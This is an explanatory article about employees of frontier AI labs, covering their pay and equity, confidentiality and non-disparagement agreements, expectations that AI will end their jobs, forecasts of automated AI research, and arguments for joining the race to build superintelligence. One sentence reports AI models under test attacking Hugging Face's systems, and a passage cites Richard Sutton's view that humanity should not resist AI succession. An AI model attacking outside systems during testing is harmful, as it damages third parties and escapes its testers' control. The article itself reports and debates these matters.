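# Employee attitudes at AI labs: why staff leave, how they describe their mission, and what they may disclose

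## Who works at frontier AI labs, and what do they sign?

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but Meta and xAI also train such models. Since about 2020, a number of current and recent employees of these companies have said publicly that the technology could do enormous harm, up to killing everyone, and some of them still work on building it. Journalists and politicians quote them as insiders. How much weight their statements deserve depends partly on how many colleagues they have, what those colleagues do, how the company pays them, and what they signed when they joined or left.

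### The companies and their staff

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which draws on the company's registration filing. More than four in five of those employees had therefore joined within the previous two years. Generalisations about what "Anthropic people" believe may not hold across the company's history, since few of its 2026 staff were there in 2021.

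OpenAI had about 4,500 people in March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to two sources who spoke to the Financial Times. Reuters repeated the figures but could not immediately verify them.

Google DeepMind's staff are harder to count. Woo's *Google DeepMind* (2025) gives 5,600 employees in September 2025, up from 2,500 two years earlier. *How many employees work at DeepMind?* (2026), by the workforce data seller Revelio Labs, estimates 4,013 for March 2026. No official figure resolves the difference. The forecasting company FutureSearch points out that DeepMind's British accounts give no average headcount, and that other companies owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, employ the staff and charged DeepMind £1.01 billion for them in 2024. The two estimates probably use different definitions of who works at DeepMind.

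A headcount would be even less informative for xAI and Meta, because their researchers work inside much larger businesses. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI and then listed its shares in June 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 字母榜 reported in *华人AI工程师也搭上了SpaceX的财富火箭* (2026) that every original xAI co-founder except Musk had left by the time of the listing.

Capabilities staff make models more powerful by designing the training methods and running the training. Safety staff study or reduce the risks, for instance by testing whether a model will help with a dangerous task, or by working on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. Policy staff deal with governments and draft the company's positions. Product staff turn a model into something customers can use, and work alongside a growing sales force.

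*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) mentions three researchers whose work ranges from safety to capabilities. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, and Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, work on safety. Jacob Coxon worked on capabilities, spending three years on research into how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. These categories can overlap with other roles, however. Benjamin Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, is the technical lead for product engineering but spends most of his time making models "helpful, harmless, and honest", which most people would call safety work.

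The mix of jobs is also changing. OpenAI planned to put most of its 2026 hires into product development, engineering, research and sales, according to the report that Reuters relayed. Many of these hires will therefore have jobs like those at any large software company.

Lab employees use three terms in nearly everything they say about the future. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people can. Superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors.

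Not everyone inside the labs likes this vocabulary. In the interview *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), Mann called AGI a loaded term and preferred "transformative AI", which he defined with a test. An employer takes on an agent for one to three months, decides to keep it, and only then learns that it is a machine. AI is transformative once machines can pass this test in about half of all jobs, weighted by pay. Recursive self-improvement has moved from speculation into business planning. Anthropic calls this process "closing the loop". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz closely reads the parts of the company's filing that he thought mattered. As he reads it, closing the loop is the core of the business plan, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not succeed.

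Three of the five companies named above exist at least partly because somebody distrusted the people already building the technology. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit, with Musk and Sam Altman among its founders. Part of the motive was fear that Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before, would end up controlling AGI alone. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading researcher, left Google to join. Five years later, OpenAI lost staff of its own. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* recounts that seven former employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Mann left OpenAI with the same group. By his account, Altman used to speak of three "tribes" at OpenAI (safety, research and startup) that had to keep one another in check. Mann thought this was the wrong way to run a company whose stated mission was to make the arrival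 of AGI safe, and said that "when push came to shove, we felt like safety wasn't the top priority". He was describing a competitor more than four years after the event, so this is one side's account. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and started xAI in 2023.

### How the pay works

Lab employees normally receive a salary and equity, which means shares in the company or a right to part of its profits. Restricted stock becomes ordinary shares after a waiting period. An option is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed when the option is granted, so it is worth something only if the share price rises. For years, OpenAI gave employees "profit participation units", which were claims on future profit rather than shares.

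Equity seldom belongs to the employee on the first day. Vesting is the schedule by which it becomes her own, and a cliff is the minimum time she has to stay before any of it does. Suppose an engineer joins with a grant of 4,800 shares at $250 each, or $1.2 million in all, which vests over four years with a one-year cliff. If she leaves after eleven months, she gets none of it. On her first anniversary 1,200 shares become hers at once, and from then on another 100 each month. If she leaves after two and a half years, she keeps 3,000 shares and gives up 1,800. Now let the share price double to $500 in the meantime. She walks out with $1.5 million and leaves $900,000 behind, so the better the company has done, the more it costs her to go. (The schedule is a common one, but companies set their own, and some have a shorter cliff or none.)

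Real grants can be far larger than that. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (2026) compares the salaries on offer to those of professional athletes and adds that equity can make early employees billionaires. In the summer of 2025, the press widely reported $100 million offers from Meta, often calling them signing bonuses. Mann was "pretty sure" that the number was real, but he spoke of $100 million over a four-year package. Unlike with a bonus paid on the first day, an employee who leaves early may receive only a fraction of that amount.

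Anthropic's accounts show that it paid its employees mostly in stock in the first half of 2026. It spent $3.152 billion on personnel, nearly six times as much as a year earlier. Stock-based pay grew by $1.9 billion, an increase equal to 60% of the half-year's personnel bill, and cash pay grew by $510 million. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic linked both increases to the growth in headcount. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, puts the cost above $100,000 per person per month. "Wages" is misleading, though, because most of the cost is stock, and its value to an employee depends on when she can sell it and at what price.

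While a company is private, there is no open market for its shares. Staff usually sell through a tender offer, a company-run sale in which they may sell some of their vested shares at a price and on a date that the company arranges. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reported in June that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out US$14 billion this way. In August OpenAI bought back nearly $7 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $852 billion. It did not bring in outside investors, and both current and former employees could sell, according to *OpenAI выкупила у сотрудников акции почти на $7 млрд* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT. Including former employees matters because someone who has left a private lab may own valuable shares but still need the company's permission to sell them.

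A stock-market listing largely removes that dependence, because anyone can then sell to anyone. When Anthropic listed, investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in an offering that closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). Trading had begun the day before, and employees could sell 10% of their holdings on that first day, as Dina (2026) noted in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. Companies commonly make staff wait before selling the rest, to avoid a surge of sales that would lower the price. xAI's remaining engineers reached the public market through SpaceX. OpenAI's staff are still waiting. Altman said that the company would not list in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round*.

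Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly hold $232 billion of equity (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That averages about $44 million each, but the average is a poor guide to what a typical employee holds, because early employees received their shares when they were cheap and most staff joined too recently to have completed a four-year vesting schedule.

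It is unclear whether so much money makes employees more or less likely to leave or speak out. Unvested shares give them a reason to stay, and perhaps to keep quiet. An employee who has already sold a few million dollars' worth of shares can afford to resign on principle, which most people in most industries cannot. A shareholder who warns the public about her own company's product may lower the value of her shares, unless listeners take the warning as a sign of how powerful the product is.

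Anthropic also issues Class E stock to its employees, except the co-founders. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this stock has no economic value and carries a vote only on certain limited matters. The vote may still matter because, on Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company who choose most of its board.

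### Four promises

Besides the terms of pay, a lab may ask an employee for up to four promises. People often call them all "NDAs", which causes confusion because they forbid different things.

A confidentiality agreement, or NDA in the strict sense, is a promise not to reveal the company's non-public information. Nearly every technology company asks employees to sign one when they start, and it normally still binds them after they leave. For example, it would forbid an employee from revealing that a model in training had failed an internal safety test for helping to make pathogens.

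A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company. It would forbid an employee to write, "They released the model in May and the safety report in July, which was reckless." Both dates are public, so a confidentiality agreement alone would allow her to publish that sentence. The non-disparagement clause forbids the criticism, even if the facts behind it are true and already in the newspapers.

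A non-disparagement agreement bars employees from criticizing the company, whereas a confidentiality agreement bars them from revealing its secrets, even flattering ones. For example, an engineer who writes that an unreleased model passed every internal safety test with the best scores the company has ever seen disparages nobody, but she breaks her confidentiality agreement. A company with real trade secrets has an ordinary reason to want confidentiality. Non-disparagement does nothing to protect those secrets, and it deprives the public of the opinions of the people who know the company best.

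In a general release, a departing employee gives up any legal claims she may have against her employer, usually those that arose before she signed, and usually in return for something such as severance pay. The release would stop her, for example, from suing for damages on the grounds that the company dismissed her for reporting a security flaw. She may still tell the story to a newspaper, provided that she reveals no confidential information and has not also signed a non-disparagement clause. The release and the clause are often in the same document.

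A noncompete is a promise not to work for a rival for a set time after leaving a company. How enforceable it is depends on where the employee works. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, treats nearly all noncompetes with employees as void, so the Amodeis and their colleagues could leave OpenAI and start a direct competitor in San Francisco. Courts in Britain, where DeepMind is based, will enforce a noncompete that they find reasonable.

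How easily someone can refuse to sign also depends on when they are asked. A new recruit who dislikes a confidentiality agreement can turn down the job. A release or a non-disparagement clause tends to come when an employee leaves, after she has done the work and while the company may still control some of what she keeps. Until 2024, for example, OpenAI made departing employees' vested equity depend on their signing.

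## Why do some researchers expect their current job to be their last?

Some people at frontier labs doubt that they will ever hold another job. In May 2024, Avital Balwit, then 25 and chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the magazine Palladium, "These next three years might be the last few years that I work." She thought AI would soon be able to do her job.

### What they have said

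According to Alan Thompson, who keeps an archive copy, Balwit's essay first appeared as *My last three years of work* (Balwit, 2024). Palladium now lists it as *My Last Five Years of Work*. The change must have come early, because a blog post dated the day of publication, *The Obsolescence of Knowledge Work* (2024), already has "five years" in the title and "three years" in the opening lines. Three years from publication is May 2027, and five years is May 2029. Balwit wrote "might", so neither date is a firm forecast, and she was giving her own opinion rather than Anthropic's.

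Balwit argued that the threat to someone's job depends on whether a model does a task better than the person who would otherwise do it. Office workers who doubt that AI threatens them often point out that it does not write prize-winning books or patent inventions, but she replied that most people don't either. She expected models to keep improving, because researchers had found that better algorithms, more data and more computing power make them predictably better, and none of the three had run out. She compared training a model to baking a cake, which the baker can decorate afterwards but cannot easily change inside. Improvement therefore comes in jumps, and an apparent plateau may only mean that the next model is still being trained.

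She expected remote computer work to be automated first, including copywriting, tax preparation and customer service. She thought electricians, gardeners and hair stylists would keep their jobs well beyond five years, because robots were improving more slowly. Regulation would keep some people employed for longer in fields such as medicine, and many customers would still want a human priest or babysitter even if a machine did the job as well. Her three-year timeline therefore applied only to office work like her own.

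Most of the essay is about whether people can be happy without work. Balwit assumed that they would have enough money, through a universal basic income or something similar, and admitted that this might feel like cheating. She then looked for evidence about the effects of idleness without the poverty and shame that usually come with unemployment. After Spain's construction industry collapsed, unemployment made people about 15% more likely to report poorer health and about a third more likely to report a mental disorder. But Canadians whose employers sent them home temporarily during the pandemic reported less distress in April 2020 than people who kept working, though the difference had disappeared by May. These workers expected to go back, so their experience is weak evidence about never working again.

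Balwit also assumed that the technology would turn out well. She reasoned that if boredom is one of humanity's main worries, somebody must have built an AGI that broadly does what people want, and that it could help people find a purpose. Her essay is much more cheerful than its treatment in Fortune (2024), which placed her alongside the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among technology professionals weighing in on an "existential crisis".

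Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a research scientist at Anthropic, helped invent diffusion models, the technique behind many AI image generators. In an August 2025 talk at MIT, *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days of the Anthropocene* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2025), he suggested that machines might be able to do his audience's intellectual work in "2 to 5-ish years". Later in the talk, he told the audience that if they had limited time to contribute, they should do something they would be proud of. He did not say how long that time might be, and he thought universities might still have tenured professors for centuries.

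Sohl-Dickstein based part of his case on a chart by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and defines a model's time horizon as the length of task that the model completes half the time. At the time of the talk, time horizons were doubling about every seven months, and he extrapolated that a model would manage a full day's work in early 2027.

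He also relied on what his colleagues believed. In his circle in San Francisco, he said, someone who expects AGI in ten years has a "really long timeline". His wife works in biotechnology, where he said people immediately list reasons why eliminating cancer is harder than it looks when asked whether they will do it. People at the frontier labs see no obvious obstacle to AGI, and he thought this was some evidence that it is near. It may well be, since they see the models first. But someone who thinks AGI is fifty years away has less reason to join a frontier lab, so some of the agreement may come from who chooses to work there.

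A conversation with a graduate student prompted the talk. The student expected AGI in about three years, but then described plans to finish a doctorate, take a postdoctoral post and look for a faculty job. Sohl-Dickstein thought people should not believe one thing over beers and another when planning their lives. He tried to apply this to his own life but found no good answer. He has two children and worries about what to teach them, and he expects to need some source of self-worth other than research. When he gave the talk at Harvard the same week, a stranger emailed to call the abstract "batshit crazy". A workshop at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, listed the same talk for April 2026.

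In late May 2026 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, posted that somebody at an AI lab had asked how people were spending the "last 300 days of work". According to *What are you doing for the last 300 days of work?*, by the Substack writer daveshap, Roose named neither the speaker nor the lab and gave no context. *AI's 300-Day Deadline*, an article on the site Stork.AI, describes the remark as overheard and words it differently. The remark could have been a joke. If it was meant literally, the 300 days would end in late March 2027, about two months before Balwit's three years run out.

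According to daveshap, the speaker meant that AI would soon be able to do anything a person does with a keyboard, screen and mouse. daveshap thought this might happen in a laboratory within 300 days, but that work would "absolutely not" end then, because executives would still have to approve the systems and staff would have to learn to use them.

People in AI safety also have slang for the time left before AGI. "Crunchtime" comes from software companies, where it means the last weeks before a release, when everyone works late. Other terms come from chess. In the early game, few outsiders cared about AI; in the midgame, interest is wide but AGI is not imminent; in the endgame, AGI is imminent. Someone who thinks the endgame has begun has a reason to put off other things.

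Two named employees of one company and an anonymous remark cannot show how common the belief is among thousands of staff, many of whom have ordinary software or sales jobs. Anthropic has surveyed employees about their use of its models, but that was not a survey about careers. In a May 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the survey results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing the sample size, the framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. A survey about whether employees expect their current job to be their last could easily have the same problems.

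### What "last job" can mean

People who say their current job will be their last can mean different things. Balwit meant that AI would do the work. An engineer with a lot of equity may mean that her shares will be worth enough for her to retire, which she could do even if AI stopped improving.

Someone else may mean that a catastrophe could come before her next job. Zvi Mowshowitz, who does not work at a lab, wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that very rapid self-improvement would probably kill everyone. Sohl-Dickstein's remark about pride suggests another meaning, that nothing a person does later could matter as much. He joked about telling one's grandchildren about it after retiring to a villa in space, so he does not seem to have been predicting a catastrophe. Finally, a person may be leaving the industry for good. A resignation alone does not show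 this, because people who leave one lab can join another. Huamani (2026) reported in September, in *'Gambling with our lives'*, that Jacob Coxon had quit Anthropic in alarm, but that does not establish that he left the industry for good.

These beliefs lead to different plans:

| What she means | Saving | Study | Family | Working hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do the work | Save hard while wages last, unless the state will provide | Avoid long degrees that lead to office jobs | Little reason to delay children | Long now, because the pay may stop |
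| The pay ends the need to work | Sell some of the employer's shares and buy other things | Anything, for pleasure | Easier to afford | Long until the shares vest, then as she likes |
| Catastrophe may come first | A pension loses much of its point | Only what is useful soon | Some would hurry to have children, others would decide against it | Long if the work reduces the danger |
| Nothing later could matter as much | A minor concern | Postpone it | Tempting to postpone | Very long |
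| She is leaving AI for good | Enough to cover a change of career | Retraining makes sense | Much as for anyone changing career | Normal |

The difference is greatest for saving. An engineer who expects AI to take her job but leave her alive should save as much as she can, since she may have decades to live without a salary, while one who expects to die in five years should spend the money. Many people probably hold a mixture of these beliefs, and it makes sense for them to save anyway, because the savings will be useful if they survive.

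The size of the risk matters as much as its kind. Suppose AI has a 20% chance each year of taking over a particular job. The job then has a 64% chance of lasting two years (0.8 × 0.8) and a 33% chance of lasting five (0.8⁵). If the yearly risk is 5%, the chance of lasting five years is 77%. A student who starts a five-year doctorate to qualify for the job would have those same five-year chances of finding it still there at the end. An employee waiting four years for a grant of shares to vest would have a 41% chance of still having her job at the higher risk, and an 81% chance at the lower.

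If the job has a 20% chance of disappearing each year, the chance that it disappears within three years is 49%. That fits Balwit's "might" fairly well, although she gave no probability.

A constant risk is a simplification, since people who expect AI to speed up its own development think the risk to their jobs will grow. If the yearly risk over five years is 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%, a job has an 86% chance of surviving the first two years, which is better than under a constant 20% risk, but only a 16% chance of surviving all five. So an employee whose job looks quite safe in 2026 and 2027 could still be right to think it will not last.

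### Will AI replace lab researchers?

AI would make a researcher's lab job her last only if the lab stopped needing her and no other employer wanted her. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from forecasters at the AI Futures Project, treats these as separate milestones. It defines a "superhuman AI researcher" as, roughly, an AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up the AI, even if those researchers were the best in the world. That would end most research jobs at labs. A "top-expert-dominating AI" could automate all white-collar work, so a dismissed researcher could not move to another office job, such as one at a bank.

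Ajeya Cotra of METR gives a more measurable definition in *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026). She counts AI research as fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. She calls the threshold arbitrary and warns that changing the definition can double or triple the number of years in a short forecast. Much of the disagreement about last jobs may come from such differences in definition.

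On tasks with checkable answers, AI has advanced faster than Sohl-Dickstein's extrapolation. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier work to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

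Research also takes judgement, and models did much worse when METR tested them on that. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below" it a year earlier.

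How much AI changes a researcher's job depends on which parts of it AI can do. Suppose a researcher spends half her week writing code and half deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, the same work takes 56% of a week (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 8), so she works 1.8 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, she would only be twice as fast. Kwa, a researcher at METR, uses this type of model to argue that a lab can write far more code without speeding up its research by the same amount, although some colleagues disagree with the assumptions. On this view, the lab still needs her until AI can choose experiments as well as she can.

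Anthropic's own research has nevertheless sped up a lot. The company gave METR access to internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR concluded that AI capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic blacked out the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping competitors.

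Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause of the speedup. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already met it, based on METR's report, though she had not seen the redacted evidence.

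Internal data from other labs are less dramatic. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with the length of real tasks that models complete at OpenAI and Google, using an 80% success rate. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times what OpenAI measured and 41 times what Google measured, and the gap was growing. Real work is messier than a test, and Naam's figures are a good reason not to read a 27-hour time horizon as "AI can do three days of my job", but they do not show that the real tasks models complete have stopped getting longer.

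Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt the premise for a different reason. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. Regulation, professional norms and inertia all slow those effects. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, while clinical trials still take years. If they are right, Balwit's tax preparers and copywriters could keep their jobs for some time after a model can do the work.

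This is less reassuring for a lab researcher. Her employer owns the model, understands it better than any customer and badly wants it to do research. The lab also needs no regulator's permission to let an AI run experiments on the lab's computers. Research jobs at labs could therefore be among the first to disappear, even if most offices change slowly. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that many people who worry little about extinction expect AGI soon but expect the outside world to change slowly. If they are right, a researcher would lose her job at the lab but find another elsewhere.

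Kapoor and his co-authors also doubt that AI can do the research itself. They see a "growing chasm" between its performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research and write papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the results. This test is probably a better guide to a researcher's prospects than any time horizon, and they plan to repeat it with better models.

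The AI Futures Project expects those models to arrive soon. Lifland and colleagues think a superhuman AI researcher will probably appear in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecaster, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had put only a 50% chance on the superhuman researcher arriving before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was METR's report on Anthropic, so the forecast relies heavily on a document whose best evidence the public cannot read. The forecast could also move back, given how far it moved in a few months.

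Kokotajlo debated the question in November 2026 with Ege Erdil, who expects slower progress. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil saw about a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Spread evenly over the time remaining, that is about 10% a year for Erdil and at least 28% for Kokotajlo. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, or roughly 5% a year. If a lab job ended as soon as AI surpassed every human expert, it would have at most a 19% chance of lasting five years, based on Kokotajlo's figure. If it lasted until full automation, the chance would be about 77%, based on Erdil's median date.

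## How do staff describe their mission?

The three best-known labs all say they work for humanity's benefit. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Anthropic's is to ensure that the world "safely makes the transition through transformative AI", and Google DeepMind's is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. DeepMind's founders used to describe a bolder mission, which was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else.

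Only DeepMind's mission mentions building anything. A company could pursue either of the other two missions by lobbying for safety laws or paying for alignment research, without training a model. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious rival came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. An employee who wants to justify her work therefore also has to explain why her own company should build the technology. Staff at different labs seem to stress different points when they explain this.

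### OpenAI and Anthropic compared

Jacob Coxon worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, and he compared the two companies in the thread announcing his resignation from Anthropic. The journalist Andy Revkin (2026) reproduced the thread in full in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes well but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe nobody else will act responsibly.

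Wu spent six years at OpenAI, partly on its Superalignment team, which studied how to keep an AI smarter than people doing what people intend. He went to Anthropic in 2024. New York Magazine interviewed him and seven other former lab employees in October 2026, and the Chinese writer 不懂经 (2026), in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, summarised the interviews. In Wu's account, OpenAI stressed the enormous benefits of AI and so had to play down the most extreme risks to some extent. Anthropic stressed the danger, and it needed a story in which its competitors were evil: OpenAI is irresponsible, China is irresponsible, so Anthropic has to push the race forward. (Wu's words have passed through Chinese, so "evil" may be stronger or weaker than what he said.)

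Coxon described something similar, telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes had "maybe excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help justify pressing on. The two accounts are consistent but not fully independent, since Wu's interview appeared a month after Coxon's thread became famous. Coxon had also spent only four months at Anthropic.

Other evidence supports the Anthropic half of the comparison. Dario Amodei has likened OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies that knowingly sell a harmful product, according to To Vima, a Greek newspaper, and people inside Anthropic say its brand strategy is to present the company as the "healthy alternative". This distrust may also have personal roots. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* summarises reporting by Keach Hagey, Altman's biographer,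 who found plenty of evidence that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety, but also power struggles and personal slights, especially between Amodei and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. If an employee's case for racing depends on OpenAI being dangerous, she has reason to ask how much of that reputation comes from these personal conflicts.

The evidence from OpenAI is more mixed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left, said in 2024 that the company was "really excited about building A.G.I.", according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. But senior people there worry too. Hours before Coxon resigned, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, posted that "for the first time, I am asking myself if things are moving too fast", as Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) recorded. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further, saying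 he favours both voluntary slowdowns and binding rules, Nolan reports.

Some of the difference may come from people sorting themselves between the companies, with staff who talk about danger leaving OpenAI for Anthropic. Jan Leike, who led safety research at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported that within weeks he had joined Anthropic "to continue the superalignment mission". Leike evidently thought of the mission as a research problem that he could take to another employer.

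Neither Coxon nor Wu compared these companies with Google DeepMind, whose former staff include Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training an AI with rewards). Sutton said in 2023 that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". He told the magazine Jacobin, in *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), that human understanding and consciousness could "go on without meat humans". These views are hard to reconcile with a mission to benefit humanity, unless the machines count as humanity's heirs. Sutton was speaking for himself, and one former employee's view is little evidence of what DeepMind's thousands of staff think.

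### The argument for building it

At Anthropic especially, the usual justification goes roughly like this:

1. Somebody will build superintelligence soon, whatever this lab does.
2. The outcome will be safer if a careful developer is at the front.
3. A developer needs frontier models of its own, both to influence its rivals and governments and to do the most useful safety research.
4. So a careful developer is right to build them.

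Staff often assume Premise 1 without arguing for it. Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah said at the Vatican in May 2026, in 不懂经's paraphrase, that if this technology is going to come, it must go well. 不懂经 points out that Olah did not raise the possibility that it might not come. Coxon recalled that some of the people he discussed Anthropic's plans with had stopped expecting regulation to arrive in time, and thought international cooperation was even less likely to.

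The premise is also partly self-fulfilling, because each lab that accepts it gives the others another reason to accept it. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, describes the industry as a chain of companies, each founded to stop an earlier one from winning. It calls the result a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would be better off cooperating. Two labs might both prefer a slow race to a fast one, but neither wants to be the only one to slow down.

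Premise 3 concerns both influence and research. Ministers and rival companies are more likely to listen to a lab that has a leading model. Some dangerous behaviour may also appear only in the most capable systems, so researchers would need those systems to study it. Pachocki goes further, believing that developers will need more powerful AI to work out how to make its successors safe.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. A careful developer could do some good by being at the front and still do more harm by joining the race. The argument needs a fourth premise, that the good outweighs the harm, and most of the serious disagreement is about that premise.

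### Joe Carlsmith's defence

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote one of the fullest defences in November 2025, when he left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic design the character of its model, Claude. He wrote the essay in a personal capacity, and it is unusual because he concedes nearly everything a critic would want.

He puts the chance that the technology will destroy humanity's future in the double digits. He thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive, and that a wiser world would forbid all of them, including Anthropic, from developing superintelligence given current knowledge. He doesn't think the medical and economic benefits justify the danger, and he sees only one viable justification, which is that someone else may build it anyway.

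Carlsmith still thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world, because a frontier lab can do some useful things better than outsiders can. It can study alignment on the most capable models and publish the results, show the public and officials when a model behaves alarmingly, and set standards that other companies copy. It can also support regulation or a pause more credibly, because either would cost it money. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic.

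Carlsmith also addresses the prisoner's dilemma between labs. He argues that it makes sense for a lab to stop because it hopes every lab will stop only if the other labs' choices are linked to its own in some way. Some companies and governments appear determined to continue regardless, so one lab's stopping would not make them stop. This is an argument against stopping alone, not against an agreement with inspections and penalties, which he supports. Coxon believes that such agreements have become more feasible among American labs since AI models under test attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

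Carlsmith separates the question of whether Anthropic does good from the question of whether he should work there. He admires the safety work of people he knows at institutions he considers more harmful than Anthropic. He argues that, as a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever her institution is already doing, but her own work may push the other way. Someone who tests models for dangerous behaviour could therefore accept that the company does net harm and still have a reason to work there. A capabilities researcher, whose job is to make the next model stronger, can't easily use that defence, so her justification depends on the company doing good overall.

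He wrote of his new job, "This is not a game humanity is ready to play." He warns that any comparison with a world without Anthropic should account for what its staff would do instead, which might include much the same safety research. He worries that with so many safety researchers in one company, they will start to think alike or hesitate to criticise it. He distrusts any scenario in which Anthropic does the right thing at crippling cost to its business. He thinks a time may come when it should drop out of the race, and wishes he were more confident that it would. In his view, the best available plan is to get lucky or to have AIs solve the alignment problem.

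### Does the sum come out positive?

A simple calculation shows how much the argument depends on the missing premise. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a careful lab stays out of the race. If the lab enters, it has a 30% chance of leading when superintelligence arrives, and leading would cut the risk by 5 percentage points. Entering therefore lowers the risk by an average of 1.5 points (0.3 × 5), to 18.5%.

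But a new competitor can also make everyone hurry, which leaves less time for safety work. The lab makes the world safer only if the hurry adds less than 1.5 points of risk. If each additional year of preparation would lower the risk by 3 points, the lab cancels its whole benefit by bringing superintelligence forward only six months.

AI companies react to their competitors. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released an impressive model in January 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "invigorating to have a new competitor" and said he would bring forward some of the company's releases, Fortune (2025) reported. But a company can release a finished model earlier without training the next one any faster, so this example is weaker evidence that competition speeds up AI development than it seems.

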